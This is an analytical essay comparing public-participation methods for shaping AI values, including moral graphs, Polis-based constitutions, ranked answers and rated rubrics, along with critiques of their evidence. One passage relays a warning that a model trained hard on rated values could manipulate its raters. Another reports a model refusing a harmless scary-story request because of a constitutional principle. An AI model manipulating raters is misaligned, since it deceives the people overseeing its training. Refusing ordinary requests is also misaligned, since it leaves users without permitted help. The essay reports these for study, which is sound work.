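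The method also violates some of Arrow's conditions. When people disagree about an edge, the software leaves it out, so the graph doesn't rank every pair. PageRank then gives every card a score, but it breaks the condition that the order of two options should depend only on how people order those two. In the example with four cards, a judgement about B and D moved B above C, although nobody had changed their mind about B and C. This may be acceptable, since every method has to violate at least one of the conditions. In December 2025, Edelman and colleagues still listed the formal properties of this kind of aggregation among their open questions.

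Klingefjord and colleagues take the single small cycle in the trial as a sign that the graph is coherent. But the graph had so few edges that few cycles could have formed. If 100 edges joined 85 cards at random, they would form about two triangles and four rings of four cards. If coin tosses then decided which way each edge pointed, about one of these six rings would be a cycle on average. The real edges mostly joined similar cards, which probably created more rings and makes a single cycle somewhat more impressive. The small number of disputes about direction is still better evidence of agreement than the scarcity of cycles, although people saw a story that argued for the move.

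### Conflicts that the graph leaves to others

The Meaning Alignment Institute expected loops to reveal conflicts in which one group can win only if another loses. It reasoned that people in such a conflict stop asking what is wise and start protecting their group. Each side claims that its own value is fuller, so their answers point in opposite directions. The Institute proposed to remove the edges involved, erase the related votes, and tell all sides clearly that the process had failed to settle the dispute. The dispute would then move to a procedure better suited to negotiating over power.

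A way of declining to answer is sensible because, without one, the larger side could win a conflict over its own interests and have the result recorded as wisdom. The Institute explicitly wanted the process to resist being used by the powerful against the powerless, or by majorities against minorities.

Loops are a poor way to detect these struggles, though. Ann, Ben and Cal produced one while sincerely trying to decide what would help the girl. If the software erased their votes, it would discard three honest judgements because of a motive none of them had.

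Many real struggles would leave no loop. Suppose a minority makes up a tenth of the people who vote on an edge, and all its members oppose the majority. On average, 15 votes would include one or two of them, and about a fifth of the time there would be none. One or two votes are unlikely to count as a substantial minority, so the edge would stand. The way the software chooses stories gives the minority some protection, because its members would more often judge comparisons between cards like their own. But the rule for dropping contested edges works best when the sides are about equal, even though small groups need it more.

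Users will still ask the question if the graph leaves out an edge. Klingefjord and colleagues say the model can then use its discretion, which in practice means the answer depends on the developer's other training. For loops, they suggest separate personalised models or another method such as voting. Separate models would give a religious user and a secular user the answers they each prefer, but the Institute started the project partly to avoid a world in which each side tunes its own model. Voting would keep a single model and let the larger group choose its answer.

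## What did the trial with 500 Americans find?

The Meaning Alignment Institute gave participants in its American trial a short survey, because a developer would have a hard time defending a ranking that those participants rejected. Much of the evidence that the trial succeeded comes from their answers.

In 2023, the Institute recruited the 500 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and matched them to the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of the three prompts, and the median time from the interview to the last story was 15 minutes.

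Participants chose their own prompt, so those who discussed abortion may not have been representative of the country even if the 500 were. Someone who found the subject painful, or thought a chatbot should stay out of it, could talk about homework instead. This matters little for the survey as a whole, but it weakens any claim about what Americans in general want a model to tell the girl.

### What participants thought of the process

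| What participants agreed with | Share |
|---|---|
| They felt well represented | 89.1% |
| Their card had a fair position in the graph | 89% |
| They gained respect for other participants | 75.2% |
| The process clarified their thinking | 71% |
| They learned something about other people's values | 70.3% |

People answered the survey on a scale from 1 to 5, and Klingefjord and colleagues counted a 4 or 5 as agreement. With 500 people, chance would shift these percentages by about four points at most.

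According to the Meaning Alignment Institute, Republicans endorsed their values even more strongly than Democrats did. They were also more likely to say the process had clarified their thinking and to trust it to produce a wise version of ChatGPT. This is encouraging because conservatives had some reason to distrust a chatbot that looks for a milder motive behind their convictions.

The Institute's summary says that 75% gained respect for people across the political divide, but its description of the question mentions only other participants. A card's title, summary and list don't show how its author votes, and the software mostly showed people cards that resembled their own. For example, if a Republican came to respect the author of a card about faith, that author may well have been another Republican.

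Nobody in the trial had used a model trained on the graph. The Institute acknowledges this and expects satisfaction to fall once a graph has consequences that some people dislike.

### Did ideological people feel less well represented?

Klingefjord and colleagues had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how ideological each participant's first message was, and sorted the messages into "not", "slightly" and "very" ideological. The ratings did not correlate with whether participants said the values they had submitted and voted for expressed what they care about.

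This is decent evidence that the interview didn't alienate large numbers of people with firm views. The trial would be less likely to detect a modest difference, because almost everyone gave a high answer and the "very ideological" group may have been small. If that group had 50 members, and 80% of them felt represented compared with 89% of everyone else, the gap could easily be due to chance. The question also covers the cards people voted for, so someone disappointed with her own card could still answer yes because she had found a better one on the selection screen.

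Klingefjord and colleagues present the result as evidence of robustness, meaning that a well-resourced outsider would struggle to push the graph towards the values that outsider wanted. But a person who has absorbed a campaign's message will probably feel well represented by a card that repeats it. A direct test would show half the participants a rousing speech before the interview and check whether their cards moved towards the speaker's position.

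### The comparison with Polis

High satisfaction means more if people are less satisfied with the alternative. The researchers therefore ran two exercises on Polis, an online platform that Anthropic had used for Collective Constitutional AI, where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. Each exercise had 300 participants, chosen to represent the United States in the same way.

| | Moral graph | Polis on rules | Polis on abortion |
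|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| Question | How should ChatGPT respond to one of three prompts? | Which rules should a chatbot follow? | How should ChatGPT respond to the girl? |
| Starting material | No cards | 25 statements from Anthropic's exercise | 25 opening messages from the graph trial |

The moral graph scored higher on every question the researchers considered relevant to legitimacy. The abortion exercise is the closer comparison because one group, in effect, voted on what people had typed before the chatbot questioned them, while the other worked with refined answers.

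The scores show that people preferred the longer process, but not which part of it they liked. In the graph trial, a chatbot asked each person about their own life and choices for several minutes. On Polis, people can take part just by voting on strangers' statements, and a session may be much shorter. The question of whether "the values you submitted" express what you care about also suits the graph process better, because nearly everyone in it submits something.

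An additional group could have separated these effects. Its members would talk to the chatbot and receive cards as before, then vote on the cards without seeing any stories or a graph. If they were just as satisfied, the interview would explain the satisfaction. The researchers could also have shown outsiders the winning cards and the winning Polis statements and asked which they would rather a model followed. The comparison only measured how people felt after taking part, and they could enjoy a process that didn't produce better guidance.

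### Accepting a position and preferring another card

Klingefjord and colleagues also showed participants their own card next to two neighbours in the graph, one that others had judged less wise and one judged wiser. When asked, 89% of participants said their value had ended up in a fair position.

In an appendix to the same paper, the researchers instead say they asked people with a "less wise" value whether they endorsed the winning value "ahead of their own", and that 89% did. The appendix refers back to the section on legitimacy, which describes only the question about fairness. Unless another question happened to get the same result, the appendix misreports an answer about fairness as an answer about which value is better.

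The woman with the "Religious Adherence" card shows why this matters. Suppose she sees "Faith-anchored personal growth" placed above her own card. She could have any of these reactions:

| Her opinion | Is the position fair? | Is the other card better? |
|---|---|---|
| The other card is wiser than mine | Yes | Yes |
| Mine is better, but the vote was honest | Yes | No |
| Both are good, and I don't mind which comes first | Yes | No |
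| Mine is better, and the voters misunderstood it | No | No |

The trial's question can't distinguish accepting an outcome from changing one's mind. For example, someone whose candidate loses an election can accept the count and still believe that most voters made a mistake.

The appendix also refers to the "winning" value, although a participant saw only the next card up, which may not have been the winner. The abstract also overstates the result by saying that 89% thought the final graph was fair. Those participants had judged the position of one card after seeing three of the 85 cards. Some participants presumably couldn't answer, because a card that is unconnected or at the top of the graph has no wiser neighbour.

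Two of the paper's larger arguments need the stronger reading. One is that the graph provides a further buffer against ideology, because ideological participants were impressed by the less ideological values that won. In the other, Klingefjord and colleagues hope that AI systems far more capable than people could add new values to the graph and that people could check the systems' moral reasoning. They cite participants' endorsement of values wiser than their own as a sign that this might work. But participants could find their card's position fair without checking anyone's reasoning.

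The weaker reading still matters because a procedure that the losing side accepts has a better claim to legitimacy than one that pleases only the winners, and legitimacy was one of the Institute's reasons for asking the public. But even this reading needs a control, such as showing some participants the same three cards with the upper and lower ones swapped. If 80% had called that order fair too, the original 89% would mostly reflect politeness or indifference. To find out which value people prefer, the researchers could have hidden the other votes and asked which card ChatGPT should follow.

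### Did Republicans and Democrats converge?

The Meaning Alignment Institute reports that Republicans and Democrats came to agree on the values ChatGPT should use, despite their different views on abortion. According to the institute, the two groups began with slightly different values, but in many cases both judged a third value wiser than either of their own.

To confirm this, the Institute searched its data for cases where a Republican had voted for value A and a Democrat for value B, but both judged value C wiser than the one they had voted for. It found some. These cases don't show how common such agreement was, but they show that it is possible, which is more than many people would expect on abortion.

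The search would succeed even if most people in both parties disagreed. Suppose five Republicans compare A with C, five Democrats compare B with C, and each person has a one-in-four chance of preferring C. The probability that at least one Republican and at least one Democrat prefer C is about 58%. A graph with 85 cards has many such trios, so the search is almost certain to find some matches.

The rule for making an edge doesn't guarantee agreement between the parties either. Suppose eight Democrats and seven Republicans vote on an edge. All eight Democrats say the new value is wiser, two Republicans agree, and the other five aren't sure. Two-thirds of the voters are in favour and nobody thinks the edge should point the other way, so it could well enter the graph on mostly Democratic votes. To prevent this, some systems use "bridging", which favours statements supported by groups that usually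 disagree. The Institute considered bridging unnecessary because it kept only edges with little disagreement about direction.

A breakdown by party would be more convincing. Each edge has too few votes for this, since 15 votes might include only five from each party. Across the whole trial, though, each party may have contributed around 500 judgements, enough to detect a gap of six or seven percentage points in how often they accepted a move.

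It would also help to know whether cards written mainly by Republicans usually sit below cards written mainly by Democrats. If they do, agreement in this graph tended to mean ranking one side's values below the other's. "Religious Adherence" ranked below a card that gives more weight to personal conscience, which a secular liberal would find easier to accept than a devout conservative would. One example doesn't establish a pattern, but someone could check for one using data the Institute has released. Republicans' greater satisfaction is some evidence against the worry, although most of them were judging the process and their own cards, not how conservative values ranked in the graph.

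### Two ways to train a model on the graph

Klingefjord and colleagues propose two methods, both of which adapt the post-training that developers already do.

One method scores replies against the winning card. For the girl's question, it would work like this:

1. The developer has the model write several replies to her.
2. A language model identifies the context, such as "when advising someone in distress".
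3. The software looks up the highest-ranked card for that context.
4. Human raters, or another language model, score how well each reply follows the card's list.
5. Training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely.

The process repeats at every turn of the conversation because the context can change. If the girl starts to panic, a card about calming her may replace one about exploring her options. This should stop the model from applying a single value to everything, but a mistake in step 2 would make it use the wrong card.

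The other method uses the order of the cards. For each card that applies in a context, the model writes a reply that follows it. If the cards rank C above B above A, the developer gets three training pairs: C's reply over B's, C's over A's, and B's over A's. A reward model learns from these pairs. This saves labor because nobody has to score the replies, but it assumes that a better value always produces a better reply. So a clumsy attempt at helping the girl think critically would rank above an excellent attempt at helping her explore her options. The model would also learn any mistakes in PageRank's order.

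A commenter on *new paper on aligning ai with human values* warned that training a model hard on the cards could cause trouble, because a model under heavy pressure to produce text that people rate highly on particular values would have an incentive to manipulate the raters. In his view, the sample dialogue in the paper went well because the researchers only prompted GPT-4 with the cards, so it pursued the values mildly and kept the common sense it had learned from ordinary human writing. If he is right, the dialogue may be a poor guide to how a model trained on the cards would behave.

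### What happened after the trial

In October 2023, the Meaning Alignment Institute planned a second graph with 100 cases instead of three and participants from around the world. It estimated that recruitment and computing would cost $50,000. It would then train a version of ChatGPT on the graph and test whether people preferred it. Users who found a case the model handled badly would say which values they wished it had used, and their answers would update the graph. Klingefjord and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they were training a model on a new, larger graph and would soon know whether users liked it.

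The plan changed over time. An undated project list from the Meaning Alignment Institute describes the larger graph as "synthetic", meaning that a language model would supply the values. The list also includes a then-unfunded proposal to build a moral graph for San Francisco's housing debates. In *Wise AI*, a funding appeal that raised $5,550, Klingefjord promised an open model, a dataset and an academic paper within four to six months, along with an evaluation by crowd workers. He warned that a graph might have to be larger than expected before it clearly improved on existing methods. The project's final report says only that the rest of the funding came from other sources.

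In 2024, the Meaning Alignment Institute released *WiseLLama-8B*, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, which was small even then. The Institute collected and generated questions that were harmful, emotionally heavy or exploratory. For each one, a language model identified what would be important to attend to in the situation and wrote a reply on that basis. The Institute then trained Llama on these replies, and on pairs of better and worse ones. The resulting model labels parts of its answers with the value that supposedly inspired them. For example, it adds a note about feeling fully alive to a suggestion to try extreme sports. The Institute released the data and code, but no accompanying paper.

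The Institute also had 78 crowd workers rate the model's answers to questions that weren't in its training data. The workers found the answers more interesting and novel, but the Institute said the findings were far from conclusive. The Institute noticed odd patterns in the training data, such as recommending rock climbing and skydiving to people regardless of their circumstances.

This model uses the format of the cards, but its values didn't come from the 500 Americans or any other participants, so its test can't show whether asking the public improves a model's behaviour. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on values collected from people and another on values invented by a language model, then having users compare the two without knowing which is which. If users couldn't tell the difference, the case for asking the public would have to rest on legitimacy, because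 the participants would have added nothing that a language model couldn't produce by itself.

No such comparison seems to have followed. Between June and August 2025, the Meaning Alignment Institute wrote about markets in an economy transformed by AI, announced its research programme on aligning AI and institutions together, and looked for people to test a social app. In December 2025, Edelman and colleagues still used the 2023 trial as their example of the method, and listed "few existing implementations" among the problems of such approaches. Klingefjord reported no new graph in the Institute's *Model Integrity and Character* in February 2026. He praised Claude's constitution for describing honesty in detail, but objected that it has no formal account of what counts as a value or how values should be revised.

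As of late 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated the trial, so the survey results and the claim of convergence rest on a single trial, run and analysed by the people who designed the method. The commenter who warned about manipulation had hoped that a dozen groups would work on the same problem separately, because each attempt would teach something.

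## What happens when people vote on principles or score answers instead?

Other teams have asked the public how a model should behave without interviewing each person about their values. The best-known exercise is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that works on public participation in technology. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe turning the public's votes on short rules into a constitution and training a model on it, which they believed nobody had done before.

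The 1,002 participants were American adults recruited to match the population by age, gender, income and region. All of them had recently read about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family, as the study required. In pilots without this requirement, many people submitted confused or off-topic statements.

The exercise ran on Polis, the platform the Meaning Alignment Institute also used for its comparison groups. Participants read statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and chose to agree, disagree or pass. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, and participants could add their own after voting on 30. The researchers cut the 1,127 statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and requests that training couldn't meet. If nearly all of the 38,252 votes went to those 275, each statement got about 140 votes on average, compared with at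 most 15 or so for an edge in the moral graph.

### How Polis finds groups and common ground

Polis stores the votes in a grid, with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It finds the two directions in which people's votes differ most and uses them as the axes of a map. People who vote alike end up close together, and a clustering algorithm divides the map into groups. The groups needn't correspond to parties or religions, because they are based only on the votes. In Anthropic's exercise, Polis found two groups, with 708 and 386 people before the researchers cleaned the data.

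Polis can then look for statements that both groups like. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) connects this with bridging. Huang and colleagues used a bridging score called group-aware consensus. They estimated the probability that a random member of each group would agree with a statement, then multiplied the probabilities. These invented statements show the effect, using the group sizes above.

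| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 98% | 40% | 78% | 0.39 |
| Y | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.56 |
| Z | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

X would beat Y in an ordinary vote, but Y has the higher bridging score because most of Group B rejects X.

The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, then took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 too. The resulting cutoff was 0.723, which meant that a statement equally popular in both groups needed support from about 85% of each. More than half of the statements fell short. Because the cutoff depended on the number of ideas in Anthropic's constitution, a constitution with fewer ideas would have led to a stricter standard of agreement.

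The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for comparing two answers. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful." They ended up with 75 principles.

### What changed when the public wrote the constitution

By the researchers' count, the public's constitution and Anthropic's shared about half of their ideas. The public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on meeting the needs of people with disabilities. Its principles also tended to describe good behaviour, while more of Anthropic's described behaviour to avoid. Anthropic's list included principles against offering medical advice and in favour of answers suitable for children, neither of which had a close match in the public's list. Anthropic's list therefore gave more grounds for a guarded answer when the girl asked about abortion.

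Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the data and settings. Both models were the size of Claude Instant, a small model that Anthropic offered at the time.

| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
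| Helpfulness, according to raters | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Social stereotypes | Less biased in all nine categories | More biased in all nine categories |
| Similarity to Americans' political opinions | 2 to 3 points lower for every political group | 2 to 3 points higher for every political group |

The researchers think the model that the public helped to shape had a seemingly poor result on political opinions because it declined to give an opinion more often than the other model did. People answering a survey seldom decline. Neither model was measurably more balanced between left and right.

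Raters also compared how safe the answers were. The models' scores differed by 22 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which means one model won about 53% of the comparisons. Huang and colleagues call the score "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it is unclear which model won, but the gap is too small to matter much.

Anthropic's 2023 post *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges that the only clear difference between the two models was a small one in bias. The two constitutions may have required much the same behaviour, or the tests may not have detected the effects of the public's changes. None of the tests directly measured whether a model followed its constitution. The researchers also trained both models on the same set of prompts, which Anthropic says was probably a mistake because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of those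 prompts.

The two models differ more in sample conversations. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it was real, and the other model replied that it had no view. When they asked for a very scary story about death, the public's model declined and the other began telling one. The researchers link the refusal to a principle in the public's constitution, "Choose the response that is least scary." The people who voted for the statement behind this principle may have wanted a chatbot that wouldn't frighten them, without thinking about horror stories.

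### Are the winning statements too vague?

Klingefjord and colleagues call winning statements vague, giving the example "Choose the response that has the most good qualities". The public's constitution also includes instructions to choose the response that is "most worthwhile" and the one that is "most acceptable". None of these seems likely to help a model choose between two replies.

Even a principle that sounds clearer can leave the important question open. One principle in the public's constitution is to choose the response least likely to harm "the user or anyone else". People who believe that abortion kills a child and people who don't can both support this, but they disagree about whether a fetus counts as "anyone else".

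Some of the other examples that Klingefjord and colleagues use are unfair. They list "The AI should not give advice" among the shared values from the exercise, but Huang and colleagues report that they left it out of the 75 principles because few people agreed with it. The list also includes a statement about rectifying historical injustices, which was one of the 21 statements the researchers had supplied and isn't among the 75 principles either.

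A vague principle also causes trouble during training. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that Constitutional AI doesn't explicitly check whether a rule applies to a given situation. A grader could therefore compare two replies to the girl by which is more accessible to people with disabilities. The public also didn't say which principle should take priority when two conflict, so the model had to decide.

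A stronger version of the complaint is that statements win because they are vague, so everyone can read their own meaning into them. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. They invent difficult cases for a rule and ask a varied set of raters whether the rule allows each one. Each case's ambiguity score is four times the share of "yes" verdicts times the share of "no" verdicts. The score is 1 if the verdicts split evenly, 0.36 if nine out of ten agree, and 0 if all agree. The rule's score is the average over all the cases.

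In four Polis exercises, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria, more ambiguous statements did not get significantly more support across the opinion groups. In a separate British experiment, where an AI system wrote statements for small groups to agree on, ambiguous statements got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more lukewarm ones. The amount of disagreement hardly changed, so vagueness apparently made supporters less enthusiastic without winning over opponents.

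This is only moderate evidence against the stronger complaint. Language models did the rating, and in the one comparison with human raters, which used 20 rules about speech at universities, their scores had a correlation of 0.48 with people's. None of the four Polis exercises was about AI. But if vagueness neither helps nor hurts a statement, the winners will be about as vague as the statements people submit. In that case, a designer who wants clearer principles should ask for clearer statements, because changing the voting rule probably won't help much.

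Asking for clearer statements may be worth the effort. Dong and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that different systems applying the same constitution agreed only 73% of the time. If the systems were choosing between two answers, they would have agreed half the time by guessing.

### Does the majority simply win?

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects instead that the exercise was a kind of majority rule, in which the principles that most participants chose would govern. This is not quite fair, because the method multiplies the groups' support, so Group B could block any statement it mostly rejected even though it was only about a third of the participants.

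Smaller minorities had no such protection. Suppose 50 people in Group A object to a statement on religious grounds and everyone else in the group agrees with it. The group's support is still 93%. If 90% of Group B also agrees, the score is 0.84, well above the cutoff. The 50 people's objection could block the statement only if Polis put them in a group of their own, and it won't do that if they vote like the rest of Group A on most other statements.

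The constitution gives no guidance where the two large groups conflicted. One statement put the common good ahead of individual rights, another put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, and both were left out because the groups did not agree on either. Leaving them out is reasonable if the aim is a document that nearly everyone can accept, but the model may still have to favour one of them when it answers a user's question.

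Klingefjord and colleagues also object to bridging because it favours what diverse people already agree on and misses what a few have learned and others might come to accept. A woman who has faced the girl's decision might propose an unusually good rule, but on Polis strangers would have to recognise its merit from a single sentence. But Polis voters, unlike participants in the moral graph trial, don't have to accept a story that a language model wrote to persuade them.

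### Ranking whole answers

In its 2025 study, OpenAI avoided vague rules by showing people answers. About a third of the roughly 1,000 participants lived in the United States. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts for which the right behaviour was a matter of opinion, ranking four replies to each prompt and explaining their choices. OpenAI generated three of the replies to reflect different views of a good answer, and the fourth came from its GPT-4o model.

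The model that applied the Model Spec ranked the same replies. Four replies form six pairs, so if OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, the 80% agreement means the model and a typical participant ordered about five of the six pairs the same way, compared with three on average for random rankings.

Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and honesty about uncertainty. It was lower mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Agreement can therefore be much lower than the 80% average on the subjects where a public exercise is most useful.

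Some of the 78% agreement could also come from the ranking model's earlier training. OpenAI notes that the model had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the Spec. A simple check would be to have the same model rank the replies without seeing the Spec. If it still agreed with people 78% of the time, the Spec would explain little of the agreement.

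OpenAI tried two methods of turning the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In one, a reasoning model suggested changes and tested whether they brought the ranking model closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher proposed changes after reading the participants' rankings and written explanations, and a model checked whether the explanations supported the changes. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this preference. But a researcher can't read everything if many more people take part.

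Some proposals only clarified wording that already meant what participants wanted, while others would have changed a principle. In its internal review, OpenAI was less willing to change the Spec's high-priority rules, especially those that users and developers can't override.

### Scoring criteria for each prompt

The same participants also judged what a good reply should contain. Hitzig and colleagues describe the resulting dataset, *CoVal*. People rated six criteria for each prompt, where +10 meant that a reply should definitely do something, −10 meant that it should definitely avoid it, and numbers near zero meant that the person cared little. They could also write and rate their own criteria. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and around 15,000 rubric items, or about 15 per prompt.

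To score a reply, the researchers first give each item a weight, which is its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. An item that averages +8 among 16 people has a weight of 16, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. An item that one person wrote and rated +10 has a weight of 10. Using only the averages would have ranked the second item higher, while adding up all the ratings would have put the first ahead by 128 to 10. With the fourth root, more raters increase an item's weight, but doubling it at the same average takes 16 times as many raters.

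Here is how this might work for the girl's question, with invented items.

| A reply that ... | Ratings | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| tells her that the decision is hers | +8 on average from 16 people | 16 |
| suggests asking an older relative | +10 from the person who wrote it | 10 |
| explains what her church teaches | +10 from eight people, −10 from eight | 0 |
| tells her she would be a bad mother | −5 on average from 16 people | −10 |

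The researchers add up the weights of the items a reply meets and divide by the highest possible total, here 26. A reply that only tells the user the decision is hers scores 62%. If it also tells her she would be a bad mother, its score falls to 23%.

The item about her church has no effect, although all 16 people feel as strongly about it as the scale allows. An item nobody cared about would have the same weight. The individual ratings would show the difference, and Hitzig and colleagues released them partly so others could try better ways of combining them. But a developer who looked only at the score would not see that people disagreed.

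The rule also favors people who write their own items, because nobody else rates those items. A single +10 counts as much as an average of +5 from 16 people. If a prompt has the six items that everyone saw and nine that individuals added, the nine could contribute 90 points, while the six would contribute 60 if they averaged +5. Showing the new items to later participants, as Polis does with new statements, would fix this.

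### How well do the scores predict what people prefer?

Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on 140 of the prompts with 982 people, 685 from the original study and 297 new. For each prompt, participants ranked three replies: the one that had originally come top, a rewrite that followed some of the criteria, and a rewrite that aimed only to be more helpful and clear.

When people preferred one of two replies, they preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Individual choices are hard to predict because people disagree. If 65% of people prefer one reply, even a score that always matches the majority's choice will be wrong about the other 35%.

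The scores did better at predicting the crowd's overall ordering. They matched the crowd's order on 75% of pairs of replies with all the items, and on 76% with a shorter version that used up to four items per prompt. Three replies make three pairs, so the scores typically matched the crowd on two of them and sometimes on all three.

On the four replies from the original study, the figures were only 61% and 58%, even though the people ranking them had rated and written the criteria. The researchers warn that the two sets of replies aren't easy to compare. One difference is that the original replies took different positions on a contested question, whereas the three later ones were all versions of the same popular reply. So the 75% mostly shows that the criteria can identify a better version of an answer people already liked. They seem to be a weaker guide to which position people want the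 model to take.

### What happens when four items replace fifteen

The shorter version is easier to use because a single reply can meet all of its items. A language model, with some human review, rewrites each item as something to do, merges overlapping ones, and selects up to four highly rated items that don't conflict.

One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny, in which a man has several wives, in rural Senegal. The full list includes an instruction to discuss only the economic advantages and leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another to include relevant Islamic context. The short version has neither instruction. It calls for a neutral tone, advantages with sources, simple analogies, and a mention of how polygyny affects gender equality.

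The short version goes against the wishes of the person who wanted the model to discuss only economic advantages, even though it looks like a compromise. It includes gender equality, the kind of subject that person asked the model to leave alone. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

In an even clearer case, closer to the girl's question, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay" without saying what those beliefs are. One of the four items is an instruction to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones, and another is an instruction not to express personal opinions. It would be hard for a model to follow both. If it followed the first, a parent with traditional beliefs would get a moral judgment that strangers had chosen and the parent hadn't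 asked for.

This example also shows that criteria for a particular prompt can still need interpretation. The researchers gave GPT-5's chat version credit for affirming same-sex relationships. Its reply left blanks for the parent's own beliefs and stressed kindness and respect, but it doesn't appear to affirm that the relationships are legitimate.

### Starting from people's reasons

Participants in the OpenAI study explained their rankings, but researchers still had to work out which general rule an explanation supported. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, automate that step with a method called Grounded Constitutional AI. They show why it is needed with a nonsense prompt, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two replies politely ask what the user means, and the person judging them prefers the longer one, writing that the shorter one seemed dismissive.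 Someone who saw only the choice might infer that people like detail.

The method draws on two existing datasets. One contains people's reasons for preferring one reply to another, and the other contains their descriptions of the principles they think AI should follow in general. The researchers wanted both because people comparing everyday replies seldom mention dangers that today's models already avoid. The method has four steps:

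1. A language model rewrites each reason or description as one or more general principles.
2. Software groups principles with similar meanings.
3. A language model summarises the most typical principles in each group.
4. The software scores the summaries and keeps the best five from each dataset.

A principle drawn from people's reasons scores well if it predicts which replies people preferred. General principles can't be tested that way, so they score well if the statements in their group are close in meaning, which the researchers treat as a rough sign of consensus. This similarity is a poor substitute for a vote, because a hundred people who all write "be honest" form a tight group whether or not anyone else thinks honesty matters most.

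The researchers then asked 51 people to compare the resulting constitution with one that an earlier method had inferred from preferences alone. Participants preferred the new constitution for themselves by 41 to 10, and for governing AI in the United States by 40 to 10, with one tie. The earlier method had produced ten rules about style, such as giving detailed answers in clear paragraphs. The new constitution included rules about avoiding false or harmful information and acting impartially.

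This is good evidence that people want a constitution to cover more than style, but weaker evidence that collecting reasons helps. The winning list also drew on people's general statements about AI, and all 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured it. A third list, made only from people's reasons for their preferences, would show how much the reasons contributed.

The clear preference between the two lists disappeared when a separate group of 50 people judged principles from them one at a time. This group gave the principles from both lists an average agreement of about 4.5 out of 5. People will agree that an AI should use clear paragraphs and also that it should avoid harmful information, but only those who saw a whole list could notice that it had no principle about harm.

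Polis has the same weakness because participants vote on each statement separately. Every principle in a set could win 90% support, and the set could still leave out something that most people consider essential. Showing voters the finished constitution and asking what is missing would be an easy precaution. Bell and colleagues describe their lists as candidates that the people affected should discuss and ratify, since nobody who supplied the reasons or values had seen the principles.

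### Comparing the formats

A developer could also combine these formats by taking a principle that won on Polis, writing two replies to the girl that follow different readings of it, and asking the voters which reading they had in mind. Huang and colleagues similarly suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour so that they can connect a principle with its results. In their exercise, one scary story might have been enough to get a principle rewritten.

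| Format | What people see | What they do | What researchers record | What happens when people disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral graph | A prompt, values cards and short stories | Describe what they attend to, then judge moves from one card to another | Cards, and edges that apply in a context | Contested edges drop out, and the model uses its discretion |
| Votes on Polis | Short statements from the researchers and other participants | Agree, disagree or pass, and add statements | Votes and opinion groups | Statements that divide the groups drop out |
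| Ranked answers | Four replies to a prompt | Rank the replies and explain why | Rankings and explanations | Researchers look for changes with broad support |
| Rated criteria (CoVal) | Replies and six criteria for a prompt | Rate each criterion from −10 to +10, and add others | Each item's ratings and number of raters | The full list keeps conflicting items but averages their ratings; the short list keeps up to four compatible items |
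| Reasons and values | Pairs of replies, or a general question about AI | Explain a preference, or describe the principles AI should follow | Principles that a language model writes from their words | The software keeps the highest-scoring principles, and people still need to ratify them |

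## How much of the result comes from the language model and the designers?

Whichever format a developer uses, other people prepare the questions that members of the public answer and decide how to combine their answers. In the American trial, GPT-4 also conducted the interviews, wrote the cards, judged which cards matched and wrote the stories.

A bigger sample doesn't correct for bias from the language model. If chance puts too many churchgoers among 500 participants, the proportion among 5,000 will probably be closer to the population's. But if GPT-4 tends to turn moral rules into remarks about feelings, it will have the same tendency in all 5,000 interviews, and the result will be just as skewed even though its margin of error is smaller.

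### Where someone else shapes the outcome

The table lists the steps of Moral Graph Elicitation in order. The directions of bias are inferred from the design because the trial didn't measure them.

| Step | Who decides | Likely direction of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | The designers | Towards values for helping one person, because each prompt comes from a single user |
| Interview questions | The designers and GPT-4 | Towards personal experience, away from duties and claims about how others should live |
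| Wording of the card | GPT-4 | Towards warm phrases that opponents can both accept |
| Cleaning and merging | The software and GPT-4 | Towards the wording of early participants |
| Cards on the selection screen | The software | Towards cards like the participant's own, and cards with lucky early votes |
| Pairs, contexts and stories | GPT-4 | Towards whichever card the story presents as the improvement |
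| Final ranking | The designers | Towards cards that GPT-4 often put at the end of a story |

Some of the language model's influence was intentional. The Meaning Alignment Institute wrote in 2023 that the model's wording makes it easier for people with different ideologies to embrace the same card. That helps a developer who wants broad acceptance, but it also makes agreement on the cards weaker evidence that people agreed before GPT-4 wrote them.

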